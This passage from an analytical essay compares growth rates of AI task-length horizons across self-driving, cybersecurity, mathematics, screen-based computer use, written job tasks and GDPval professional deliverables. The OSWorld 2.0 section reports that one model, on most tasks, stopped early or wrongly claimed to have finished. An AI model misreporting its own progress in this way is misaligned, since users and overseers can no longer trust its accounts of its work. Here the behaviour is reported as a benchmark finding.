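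Self-driving is the clear outlier in METR's comparison and the only domain where the data come from ordinary use. Tesla owners record when they have to take over from the company's Full Self-Driving software. METR converted miles to hours by assuming equal distances in cities, at 30 miles an hour, and on highways, at 60. It then multiplied the hours by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because a system that fails at a constant rate, once every k hours on average, has an even chance of lasting 0.69 × k hours.

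Driving had a long horizon but slow growth, so it was not simply behind other domains. The volunteers' tracker showed about 340 miles between critical takeovers for version 13.2.9, released in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). On METR's assumptions, that is 8.5 hours of driving and a horizon of almost six hours, compared with about 100 minutes for software at the time. Counting all takeovers, not just critical ones, would shorten the driving horizon.

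A driving horizon also measures something different from a software horizon. Two people can split a long drive by swapping seats at a rest stop, so by METR's definition a ten-hour drive is closer to many short tasks than to one long task. Doubling the driving horizon means halving the failures per mile, and the individual manoeuvres don't have to get harder.

The trend has changed since METR's study. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, used the same volunteer tracker in June 2026 and estimated that miles between critical takeovers double every 0.97 years. The estimate comes from six data points and gives the newest the most weight. It places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, almost a year before its release. Moving that point to the right date barely changes the fitted doubling time, but it does change the shape of the curve:

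| Period | Miles between critical takeovers | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 to May 2025 | 128 to 395 | About 25 months |
| May 2025 to June 2026 | 395 to 1,950 | Between 5 and 6 months |

The older rate is close to METR's, and the recent one is close to the rates METR found for software. But the recent gain comes almost entirely from the step between versions 13 and 14, so these similarities are weak evidence. The data are also fragile. Version 14.1 seemed to reach 9,263 miles between critical takeovers, but only a few early users had driven it, and the version 14 figure fell below 2,000 as more people joined. Roth found no critical takeover in 76% of the version 14 records, so a small number of events determines the average. METR had already warned that owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well.

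Tesla is probably not at the frontier of self-driving either. For 2025, Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles and 174 takeovers to California, or one takeover every 19,234 miles, according to the American advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. That distance is longer than in 2024 and about ten times Tesla's figure, although Waymo's test reports and Tesla owners' records count different events on different roads. METR would have needed more detailed data to include Waymo. Its other trend lines follow the best model available at each date, but this one follows only Tesla, so the slow growth up to 2025 may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving as a whole.

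### Cybersecurity and mathematics

Since METR's comparison, most new horizon estimates outside general software have been for cybersecurity. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets its own trend beside METR's. Growth rates depend on the starting date, so the useful comparison is between periods that start together:

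| Models released since | Cybersecurity doubling time | Software doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.8 months (Lyptus Research) | 6.4 months (METR) |
| 2024 | 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 2.9 months (METR) |
| Late 2024, at 80% success | 4.7 months (AISI) | 4.2 months (AISI, from METR's data) |

At the Lyptus and METR rates since 2024, software would pull ahead of cybersecurity by a factor of 16 in two years, compared with only 1.5 at AISI's rates. AISI's comparison is better matched because one group fitted both trends at the same success rate.

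AISI's estimate is still not very stable. It put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and had lowered that to 4.7 months by February 2026. Leaving out any one model moves the later figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded the trend. AISI could not say whether growth had sped up permanently, partly because these models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. Cybersecurity is also a weak test of the common-rate hypothesis, because METR's software tasks already include it and the skills overlap.

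Mathematics gives some evidence of a lasting difference. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 50 problems from a website where people use mathematics and programming to find a single number. They found that the best models' horizons were doubling about every 75 days in data up to April 2026. The human times come from the five fastest solvers of each problem, timed from its publication, so the horizons are shorter than they would be with typical solvers. This bias would distort the doubling time only if it changed with problem difficulty.

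METR's November 2026 doubling time for software is 110 days. Mathematics was also faster in METR's 2025 comparison, with a doubling time of about three months for Mock AIME against about four for software. If the newer rates lasted, the ratio of the mathematics time horizon to the software one would grow almost threefold each year. However, the difference could also arise if success rates fall less steeply with task length on Project Euler than on METR's tasks.

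## Operating software through the screen

In early 2025, AI was far worse at operating a computer through its screen than at programming, but METR found that the two skills were improving at about the same rate. If that continued, the best models of late 2026 would use a desktop about as well as the best models of late 2024 programmed. Enough results are now available to check this projection.

### How OSWorld tests computer use

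An AI agent that uses a computer repeatedly receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, a drag or typing, and gets a new screenshot showing the result. OSWorld, the best-known benchmark of this skill, has 369 tasks in programs such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice office suite. Scripts check the final state of the machine, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*. If the task was to change a setting, for example, a script can look up whether it changed. People complete about 72% of the tasks, and Epoch AI gives their median time as about 112 seconds.

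Because OSWorld checks only the end state, an agent can avoid much of the clicking. Epoch AI found that typing commands into a terminal and writing short Python scripts "can go a long way" on the benchmark. Some of the progress described below may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of the screen.

### From 42% to 86%

| Date | Best model or system | Score | Implied 50% horizon |
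|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 5.6 minutes |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 9 minutes |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | 20 minutes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes |

The two middle scores come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, the June score from R&D World (2026), and the August score from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results. Epoch AI had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, about half a year too early.

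The first score is not strictly comparable with the others. In July 2025, XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that runs the benchmark, repaired faulty tasks and named the repaired version OSWorld-Verified (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Test setups have changed too. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.8% after a fix to its zoom tool and an eightfold increase in how much text it could produce per turn, according to gentic.news. The August score is for a model working from the screen without extra channels for code. The best system on the full leaderboard scores 90.2%.

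The horizons in the table come from a simplified version of METR's method that treats every task as taking 155 seconds, which is 112 seconds divided by the human success rate. At METR's assumed slope of 0.6 per doubling, a score of 86% puts the horizon three doublings above 155 seconds, at 21 minutes. The horizon grew from 1.8 to 21 minutes in about 16 months, doubling every 4.5 months.

### Where the short tasks stop being informative

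The 21-minute horizon is a long extrapolation, because half the benchmark's tasks take people under two minutes. With a slope of 0.3, the same 86% would imply a horizon of almost three hours, and with a slope of 1.2, only seven minutes. The doubling time since spring 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 2.3 to 9 months. That range is too wide to tell whether computer use is catching up with software or falling behind.

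Small flaws in the tasks also distort the horizon more when scores are high. If one task in ten were impossible to pass, a model scoring 86% would be succeeding on 96% of the valid tasks, and its horizon would be 90 minutes instead of 21. The same flaw would lengthen the spring 2025 horizon by only a quarter. Scores much above 80% are therefore a poor measure of how good a model is. Mengqi Yuan, who led the work on a harder successor, told Snorkel AI that the original was "nearly saturated".

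In June, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced a successor benchmark of the same name. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses for a conference. It must find the account codes in a policy document, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and look up the employee number in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what it should do. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the main score counts only tasks where the agent passes all of them. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored over 83% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

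### Did the two-year lag hold?

Having the same models on both benchmarks makes it possible to estimate the slope that METR had to assume. The typical task on OSWorld 2.0 is 37 times as long as the 155 seconds used above, or 5.2 doublings:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | Fall in log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 0.57 |

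Both values are close to 0.6, so a slope like the 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, which would have meant that computer use was falling behind, looks unlikely. METR cautions that a slope estimated from two benchmarks can mislead when their tasks differ in more than length, as these do. OSWorld 2.0 has stricter scoring, and its developers deliberately included situations that agents find difficult. Both differences would make the slope look steeper than it is. The human times for OSWorld 2.0 are also rough, since two annotators per task each gave a range such as 10 to 30 minutes.

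The newest results depend much less on slope because they are closer to 50%. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort and tool settings, at 31.4% and 44.3%. The difference may come from the benchmark's August release, which changed both tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev. Based on the higher score, AI now does about as well on 96-minute tasks as it did on two-minute tasks in spring 2025.

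To turn horizons into lags, take METR's figures for software, a horizon of about 100 minutes in spring 2025 after doubling roughly every four months. Software would have passed a horizon of h minutes 4 × log₂(100/h) months before then. For a computer-use result m months after spring 2025:

lag = m + 4 × log₂(100/h)

| Date | Result | Computer-use horizon | Lag behind software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 42.5% on OSWorld | 1.8 minutes | 23 months |
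| June 2026 | 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified | 20 minutes | 23 months |
| June 2026 | 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | 20 minutes | 23 months |
| About September 2026 | 31% to 44% on OSWorld 2.0 | 39 to 74 minutes | 19 to 22 months |

The prediction held up well. Computer use has kept pace with software and may have gained a few months on it. The first lag is probably an underestimate, because software grew more slowly before 2024 and GPT-4 already had a four-minute horizon in March 2023. The original lag would then be at least 25 months, and computer use would have caught up slightly more. Software's 27-hour horizon in November is 22 to 42 times Opus 5's horizon on computer use, down from about 50 times in early 2025. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 is on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard yet, so the current gap may be smaller.

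I would not read much into the apparent catch-up of the last few months. Anthropic's 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from modified tasks and grading, and OpenAI reports results on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. On that subset, *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model earned 72.6% of the available partial credit and Opus 5 earned 70.2%. Where a company and Snorkel AI tested the same model, their results mostly agree. For example, OpenAI reported 62.6% of partial credit for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI found 62.7%.

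The more serious complication is that agents do much of this work by programming. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct access to applications, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these methods and the visible interface. GPT-5.5 passed a task built around Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. If agents get better at desktop work because they get better at programming, similar growth rates in the two are unsurprising, and are weaker evidence about work that agents can't do with code.

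### Length, precision and unfamiliar software

Even the best result leaves more than half of the long workflows unfinished, and the failures involve more than minor errors. In its higher-scoring run, Opus 5 earned 77.7% of the available credit overall, which implies an average of about 60% on the tasks it did not complete.

Most of the drop from the old benchmark to the new one is what longer tasks alone would produce. If precise mouse work or unfamiliar software were a large additional obstacle, scores on OSWorld 2.0 should be lower than a slope of 0.6 predicts, and they aren't. Length also matters within the benchmark:

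| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

The completion rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, until they pass two hours, and then it drops sharply. Each group has only about 20 tasks, so a single task changes the group's rate by about five percentage points, and the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

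*OSWORLD 2.0* instead concludes from its data that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, while an agent clicks where the pop-up was in the last screenshot. The difference between human and AI difficulty is real, but the evidence for its size is weak. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 9 or 18 tasks, and the difficulty ratings are averages over five models, three of which completed less than a tenth of the benchmark.

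Precision seems to be less of an obstacle than it was on the original OSWorld benchmark, where most early failures involved inaccurate clicks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right item in screenshots of professional software, GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 11% of the tasks that require visual or spatial precision, compared with 13% overall, and Opus 4.7 completed 13%, compared with 14% overall.

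Unfamiliar software is harder to rule out as a cause of failure. Each model completed only two of the 22 tasks (9%) that required following a tutorial, but this is a small sample. In another task, an agent had to use the engineering program FreeCAD to rebuild a support bracket from a drawing. After 202 steps it had earned 35% of the credit. Agents on this task produced parts that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Knowing which button to press would not have fixed this, because the agents also had to match every dimension to the right feature and check the finished part. Editing images and video in graphical programs raises similar problems.

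Agents fail long tasks mostly because they lose track of what's happening and don't check their work. In one purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the approved vendors partway through, and agents kept following the old rules or missed a late approval. On 83% of tasks, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly reported that it had finished. It reached the step or time limit on only one task, and raising its limit from 150 steps to 500 left its completion rate at 13%. All the models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

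Results are similar for newer models on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional work. The best score Snorkel AI lists for the revised version is 47.5%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. The test is weaker evidence about operating software through the screen, because graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks.

Agents have at least become much faster. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents could take tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a few, mainly because the models spent so long planning and reflecting. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median human time. Cost is a bigger obstacle when completion rates are low. In June, GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or almost $200 per completed workflow, and Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per completed workflow.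 Those figures exclude the time someone would need to check which attempts had succeeded.

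## Text-based tasks in 22 job families

Most occupations involve some writing, even if it is only a restaurant bill or a shift roster. Researchers at MIT FutureTech are asking experienced workers to judge how well AI does this part of their jobs. In July 2026, Mertens and colleagues published an updated analysis with more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 AI models. The newest models, such as GPT-5, were released in August 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The study is still useful for comparing growth rates, because it tests the same models on tasks from 22 groups of occupations, or job families, and uses the same rating scale throughout.

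### From job descriptions to ratings

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened all 18,786 task descriptions and kept the 63% for which it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time. GPT-5 turned these into concrete scenarios of up to about 150 words and checked that each scenario contained all the necessary information and needed only a written answer. The July analysis covers 12,078 scenarios for 6,648 of the tasks.

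One five-minute scenario involves preparing three restaurant bills, with different tax rates for food and alcohol and half-price appetisers before 6 p.m. A weak answer listed half a plate of calamari at $6 instead of $3. A one-week scenario involves designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results.

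Five models answered each scenario in at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated all five answers from 1 to 9, as a manager would see them. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. A score of 1 to 3 means the work needs substantial or complete redoing, 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing, and 7 or higher means it is usable without edits. A 7 is just sufficient, an 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 exceeds it. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. "Success" below means a score of at least 7.

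### Success by job family

Success ranges from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The first version of the study, from March 2026, had only 17,205 ratings, but its breakdown shows how the families compare. This table includes the 12 families with the most ratings and three smaller ones:

| Job family | Ratings | Success | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length (standard error) |
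|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | 72.5% | 0.13 (0.58) |
| Personal care and service | 485 | 68.9% | 0.93 (0.27) |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1,395 | 65.9% | 0.20 (0.12) |
| Food preparation and serving | 835 | 65.5% | 0.01 (0.17) |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63.2% | 0.17 (0.10) |
| Sales | 855 | 62.6% | 0.25 (0.15) |
| Community and social service | 720 | 62.2% | 0.25 (0.16) |
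| Education and library | 1,615 | 60.4% | 0.28 (0.14) |
| Business and financial operations | 1,475 | 56.7% | 0.20 (0.12) |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% | 0.25 (0.09) |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,035 | 55.2% | 0.41 (0.12) |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 52.8% | 0.45 (0.18) |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% | 0.31 (0.10) |
| Life, physical and social science | 595 | 51.8% | 0.18 (0.16) |
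| Legal | 250 | 46.8% | 0.04 (0.32) |

Between March and July, success in legal work rose from 46.8% to 49.8% and success in repair work fell from 72.5% to 69.0%. Part of the original spread was probably due to chance, since both families had few ratings.

The ranking of job families is also a poor guide to where AI is strongest. Computer and mathematical work scores almost ten points below food preparation, though software is one of AI's best fields by most other measures. Harder tasks or stricter raters in technical jobs could explain this.

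The length slopes are even less certain. In the March data, personal care stood out with a slope of 0.93. In July, about half the families had slopes that differed reliably from zero, all between 0.14 and 0.39. The other half may have flat slopes or too few ratings to detect a trend. With standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2, estimation error alone could produce much of the variation in the table, though Mertens and colleagues say that the slopes differ sharply between families.

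### Waves and tides

Mertens and colleagues distinguish two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply with task length, so AI handles nearly all tasks below a certain length and fails at nearly all tasks well above it. As models improve, that length increases. In a "rising tide", task length has little effect on success, and each improvement raises success on short and long tasks together. The researchers see METR's software results as closer to a crashing wave and their own as a rising tide.

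The left half of this table uses their fitted curve for frontier models. The right half starts from the same success rate on 1.5-hour tasks and applies the same improvement, but with METR's average software slope of 0.6 per doubling:

| Human time | Tide, spring 2024 | Tide, summer 2025 | Steep slope, spring 2024 | Steep slope, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 95% | 97% |
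| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The two halves improve equally fast in log-odds, so the steep slope alone does not make the change sudden. Slope determines whether short and long tasks become automatable together or one after another. How quickly AI masters a particular task depends only on how fast the log-odds of success on that task rise. Frontier models in the study gain 0.411 in log-odds a year, or 0.034 a month, and at that pace a task would take almost 11 years to go from 10% success to 90%. METR's software tasks were gaining about 0.15 a month over much of the same period, and at that pace the same rise would take about two and a half years. Workers whose tasks improved at the software rate could be caught off guard even if task length made no difference to success rates.

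There is good evidence that newer models improved equally at all task lengths. Models released in 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about 0.36 in log-odds, and their length slope is almost identical, at 0.27 compared with 0.28. After adjustment for release period, however, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the values learned in training) beat smaller ones by 0.41 on five-minute tasks but by only 0.17 on 24-hour tasks. Greater size alone would therefore have helped short tasks more than long ones, so newer models must also have improved in other ways.

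Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, frontier models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length, and do better than an average worker on 78% to 91%. They treat this projection as an upper bound because the computing power behind recent progress may become too expensive to keep expanding. On the same curve, success on 1.5-hour tasks would not reach 99% until 2034, though that date is rough because it depends heavily on the choice of S-shaped curve.

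### Do the job families improve at the same rate?

In an appendix, Mertens and colleagues test something close to the common-rate hypothesis by comparing older and newer models within each job family. They use only tasks that models from both periods attempted, so that a change in the mix of tasks doesn't look like a change in ability. They find that models improved by a similar amount in most families. Some variation remains, which they think may reflect differences in how the tasks are structured.

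This comparison can detect large differences between the biggest job families but not between small ones. If the July ratings are spread across families as they were in March, computer and mathematical work has about 6,900 of them. Its gain would then have a margin of error of about ±0.1, compared with an average gain of 0.36. Legal work would have about 900 ratings and a margin of almost ±0.3, so the study could not distinguish a gain of half or one and a half times the average from the average itself. Using only shared tasks widens these margins.

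A gap in success rates between job families also doesn't show that AI is improving faster in one of them, because the gap could just as well be constant. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, takes the gap between legal and repair work as a sign that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations. That gap is about 0.8 in log-odds, which amounts to a constant two-year lag if both families gain 0.411 a year.

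The similar gains are good evidence that subject matter makes little difference to how fast AI improves at short written answers, but weaker evidence that AI improves at the same rate across kinds of work. A lawyer's memo and a hotel manager's roster require different knowledge, but in this study both are responses of at most 700 words to a short prompt. A model that gets better at following detailed instructions will improve at both. The memo and the roster are much more like each other than like editing a video or running an experiment.

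### Why the 2.7-month doubling time misleads

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task frontier models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This seems to mean that text-based work is improving faster than software, whose time horizon was doubling about every four months over much of the same period. But much of that apparent speed comes from the flat length slope. With the slope given per tenfold increase in length, the formula for the doubling time is:

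doubling time = length slope × log₁₀ 2 / monthly gain in log-odds

For frontier models, the slope is 0.308 per tenfold increase in length, slightly steeper than the 0.27 for all models. Since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308 × 0.301 = 0.093. The models gain 0.034 a month, so they need about 2.7 months to make up for the extra length. The same gain gives very different doubling times at other slopes:

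| Source of the slope | Slope per tenfold | Slope per doubling | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted for occupation | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.5 months |
| All models | 0.27 | 0.08 | 2.4 months |
| Frontier models | 0.308 | 0.09 | 2.7 months |
| METR's data, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.33 | 9.5 months |
| METR's average for individual models | 2.0 | 0.6 | 17.5 months |

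The AI improves equally fast in every row. The two METR slopes probably differ because METR fits a separate curve to each model, while the re-estimate pools all of them. Pooling very weak and very strong models makes success seem less dependent on task length.

The same problem affects comparisons between job families. If two families gain equally but have slopes of 0.14 and 0.39, their doubling times are 1.2 and 3.4 months. Someone who looked only at doubling times would conclude that the first was improving almost three times as fast as the second.

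The time horizon stops being a useful measure when the slope is this flat. On the study's curve, frontier models of summer 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, or most of a working year, and an 80% horizon of under three minutes. On METR's tasks, the two horizons usually differ only four- to sixfold. The study's slope is also well below METR's cut-off of 0.25 per doubling.

For tasks between five minutes and 24 hours long, the share of answers that fail halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This range applies only around the end of 2024, because on an S-shaped curve the halving time changes as the success rate rises.

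### Why length matters so little

METR's task set includes very short, easy tasks that models almost always complete, which could make its slope look steep. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope only fell from 1.08 to 0.99. They think METR's slope is steeper than theirs mainly because METR's tasks have definite right answers, while their own are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills. They found no sign that pooling models had flattened their own slope.

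Another possible cause is error in the task times. METR timed people on many of its tasks, but the MIT raters estimated how long each scenario would take. Random errors in those estimates would hide part of the effect of task length. In a simulation, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope of 1.08 and added random errors to the reported times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical estimate was off by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

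The simulation probably overstates how much error it would take to flatten the slope, because it treats the reported times as correct and adds errors to them, when they already contain the raters' errors. If those errors account for part of the spread in reported times, a typical error of a factor of about 2.5 is enough to flatten the slope from 1.08 to 0.27. Most tasks would then fall within a roughly eightfold range of lengths, instead of the roughly 70-fold range that raters reported. This correction is large but not unreasonable, since every scenario fits in 150 words.

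The cap on answers makes the longest times especially doubtful. A specialist who spent a week designing a leadership programme would produce far more than 700 words. The rater judges whether a short outline is acceptable but reports the time for the full job, or perhaps for something in between. If AI only has to write the outline, a "one-week" task may be little harder for it than a "four-hour" one. *Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, adds that raters may have judged long answers more generously or grown tired, either of which would flatten the slope further.

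Disagreement between raters would also flatten the slope, but it would hardly change the doubling time. If some raters accept almost anything and others almost nothing, success depends less on both task length and how good the model is, so the slope and the monthly gain shrink by about the same factor. The doubling time is therefore too short if the flat slope comes from errors in the task times, but roughly right if it comes from inconsistent ratings.

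The common-rate hypothesis could therefore still be true. Suppose text-based work has the same underlying slope (0.6 per doubling) and gain (0.15 a month) as software, but inconsistent ratings shrink both by a factor of 4.4. The gain would then be 0.034 a month, as observed. The slope would be 0.14 per doubling, and modest errors in the times could lower it to the observed 0.09. But the data fit equally well if ratings are consistent and text-based work is improving at about a quarter of the software rate in log-odds. Only one person rated each answer, so the study has no measure of how much raters disagree. Having several people rate the same answers would help decide between these explanations.

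### What the prompts leave out

Each scenario contains everything the model needs, whereas real work often involves finding the relevant file, asking a colleague what a request means or noticing that a figure is out of date. The models couldn't open files, use software or ask follow-up questions. One four-hour scenario calls for a 10-to-12-slide project presentation, but the model returns only text, so the scenario doesn't test whether the model can make the slides. Mertens told Murray that the success rates do not show what share of tasks companies can or should automate today.

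Text-based tasks leave out the most work in manual occupations. The 69% success rate in installation, maintenance and repair covers tasks such as planning or explaining work in writing, but not the repair itself. The sample also contains relatively little blue-collar work. Mertens and colleagues warn that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit may also be harder to automate, which would make the overall success rate too high.

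Raters had to confirm that a scenario was realistic and representative of the task, and the researchers replaced any that failed. They discarded about 35% of the collected data because of failed attention checks, implausible times, repetitive scores and similar problems. They could directly verify the work experience of some raters, whose responses did not differ meaningfully from the rest. These checks address careless or unqualified raters, but not the parts of a job that the prompt omits.

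*Rising Tides* objects that someone still has to check a "minimally sufficient" legal brief, which could use up the time saved. It also says raters probably guessed they were judging AI, because they came from Prolific, a recruitment platform that markets itself to AI developers. Both are fair objections to the measured success rate, but they matter less for its growth. Requiring a higher score lowers the success rate a lot but doesn't make progress look slower. The gap in log-odds between models from 2025 and older ones is 0.36 for scores of at least 7 and for scores of at least 8, and 0.41 for a score of 9.

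The effect of leaving out files and missing information is harder to predict. A constant obstacle would not change AI's growth rate. But models have since become much better at working with files and software, so they may be improving faster on whole tasks than on the written part alone.

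## Professional documents, writing and data analysis

Professionals usually deliver their work as files, such as reports, spreadsheets or slides, and often build them from other files. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, tests AI on whole tasks of this kind. In one example from Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF manual for handling reservations.

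Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, picking the mainly digital ones with the highest total earnings in each sector. The 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and order clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI's 2025 results cover 220 of these, five per occupation. The task writers estimated that half of the 220 take a professional five hours or more and that the longest takes 100 hours. These estimates are not comparable with METR's hours, which come from people new to a project.

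Each model attempts every task three times, and three experts compare each attempt with the professional's work. That makes nine comparisons per task and almost 2,000 per model, and each comparison takes over an hour. The comparisons are blind, but the experts can sometimes guess which work is the AI's. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

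### Scores since 2024

| Model | Released | Win-or-tie rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | −1.95 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | −0.61 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | −0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's April 2026 release | April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.73 |

The scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, and the GPT-5.4 score comes from its *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. The April figure is OpenAI's launch score on Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues call their figures for GPT-4o and o3 "win rates", but these appear to include ties, because their GPT-5 figure of 39.0% is almost identical to the win-or-tie rate in the table.

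In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear. If that trend had continued at its pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the models would have reached 70.9% in early 2027, but they reached it in December 2025.

Some of that jump may have come from easy formatting fixes. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to turn its pages into images and look at them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. A model can gain only once from learning to check its pages, so the pace of improvement since GPT-5, about 0.26 in log-odds a month, may not last.

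From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the log-odds rose by about 0.10 a month, roughly three times the 0.034 that Mertens and colleagues found for short written answers over much of the same period. This is consistent with AI having improved faster on whole tasks than on the written part alone, though the studies also used different raters and standards.

Across the whole table, the gain is 0.16 a month, about the same as on METR's software tasks. I don't think this is strong evidence for a common rate, because a win-or-tie rate compares the AI with a person, and how fast it rises depends partly on how consistently the experts judge.

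### When the graders disagree

Two experts who judged the same pair of deliverables agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the experts disagreed a lot.

This makes high scores hard to interpret. If there were no ties and every expert were equally likely to pick the worse deliverable, agreement of 71% would imply an error rate of about 18%, and a model whose work was always better would score only 82%. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, so these assumptions can't all hold. Ties raise the score, and experts probably disagree less when one deliverable is clearly better. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement about weak models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Still, at this level, a gain of a few points could be due as much to the graders as to the model.

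OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Since chance alone would give 50%, the grader's agreement above chance is about three quarters of that between experts. It agrees less with experts when judging OpenAI's own stronger models, which would be consistent with models favouring their own style. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Three of those are in software development, leaving only two tasks it can reliably grade for that occupation.

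Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates newer models on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866. Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are nine and ten points behind, so Opus 5.5 would beat either only about 51% of the time. The scale's reference point is another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1,600. Opus 5.5 should beat that model in 82% of comparisons, but the ratings don't show how often it would beat a professional.

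### Losses and the cost of checking

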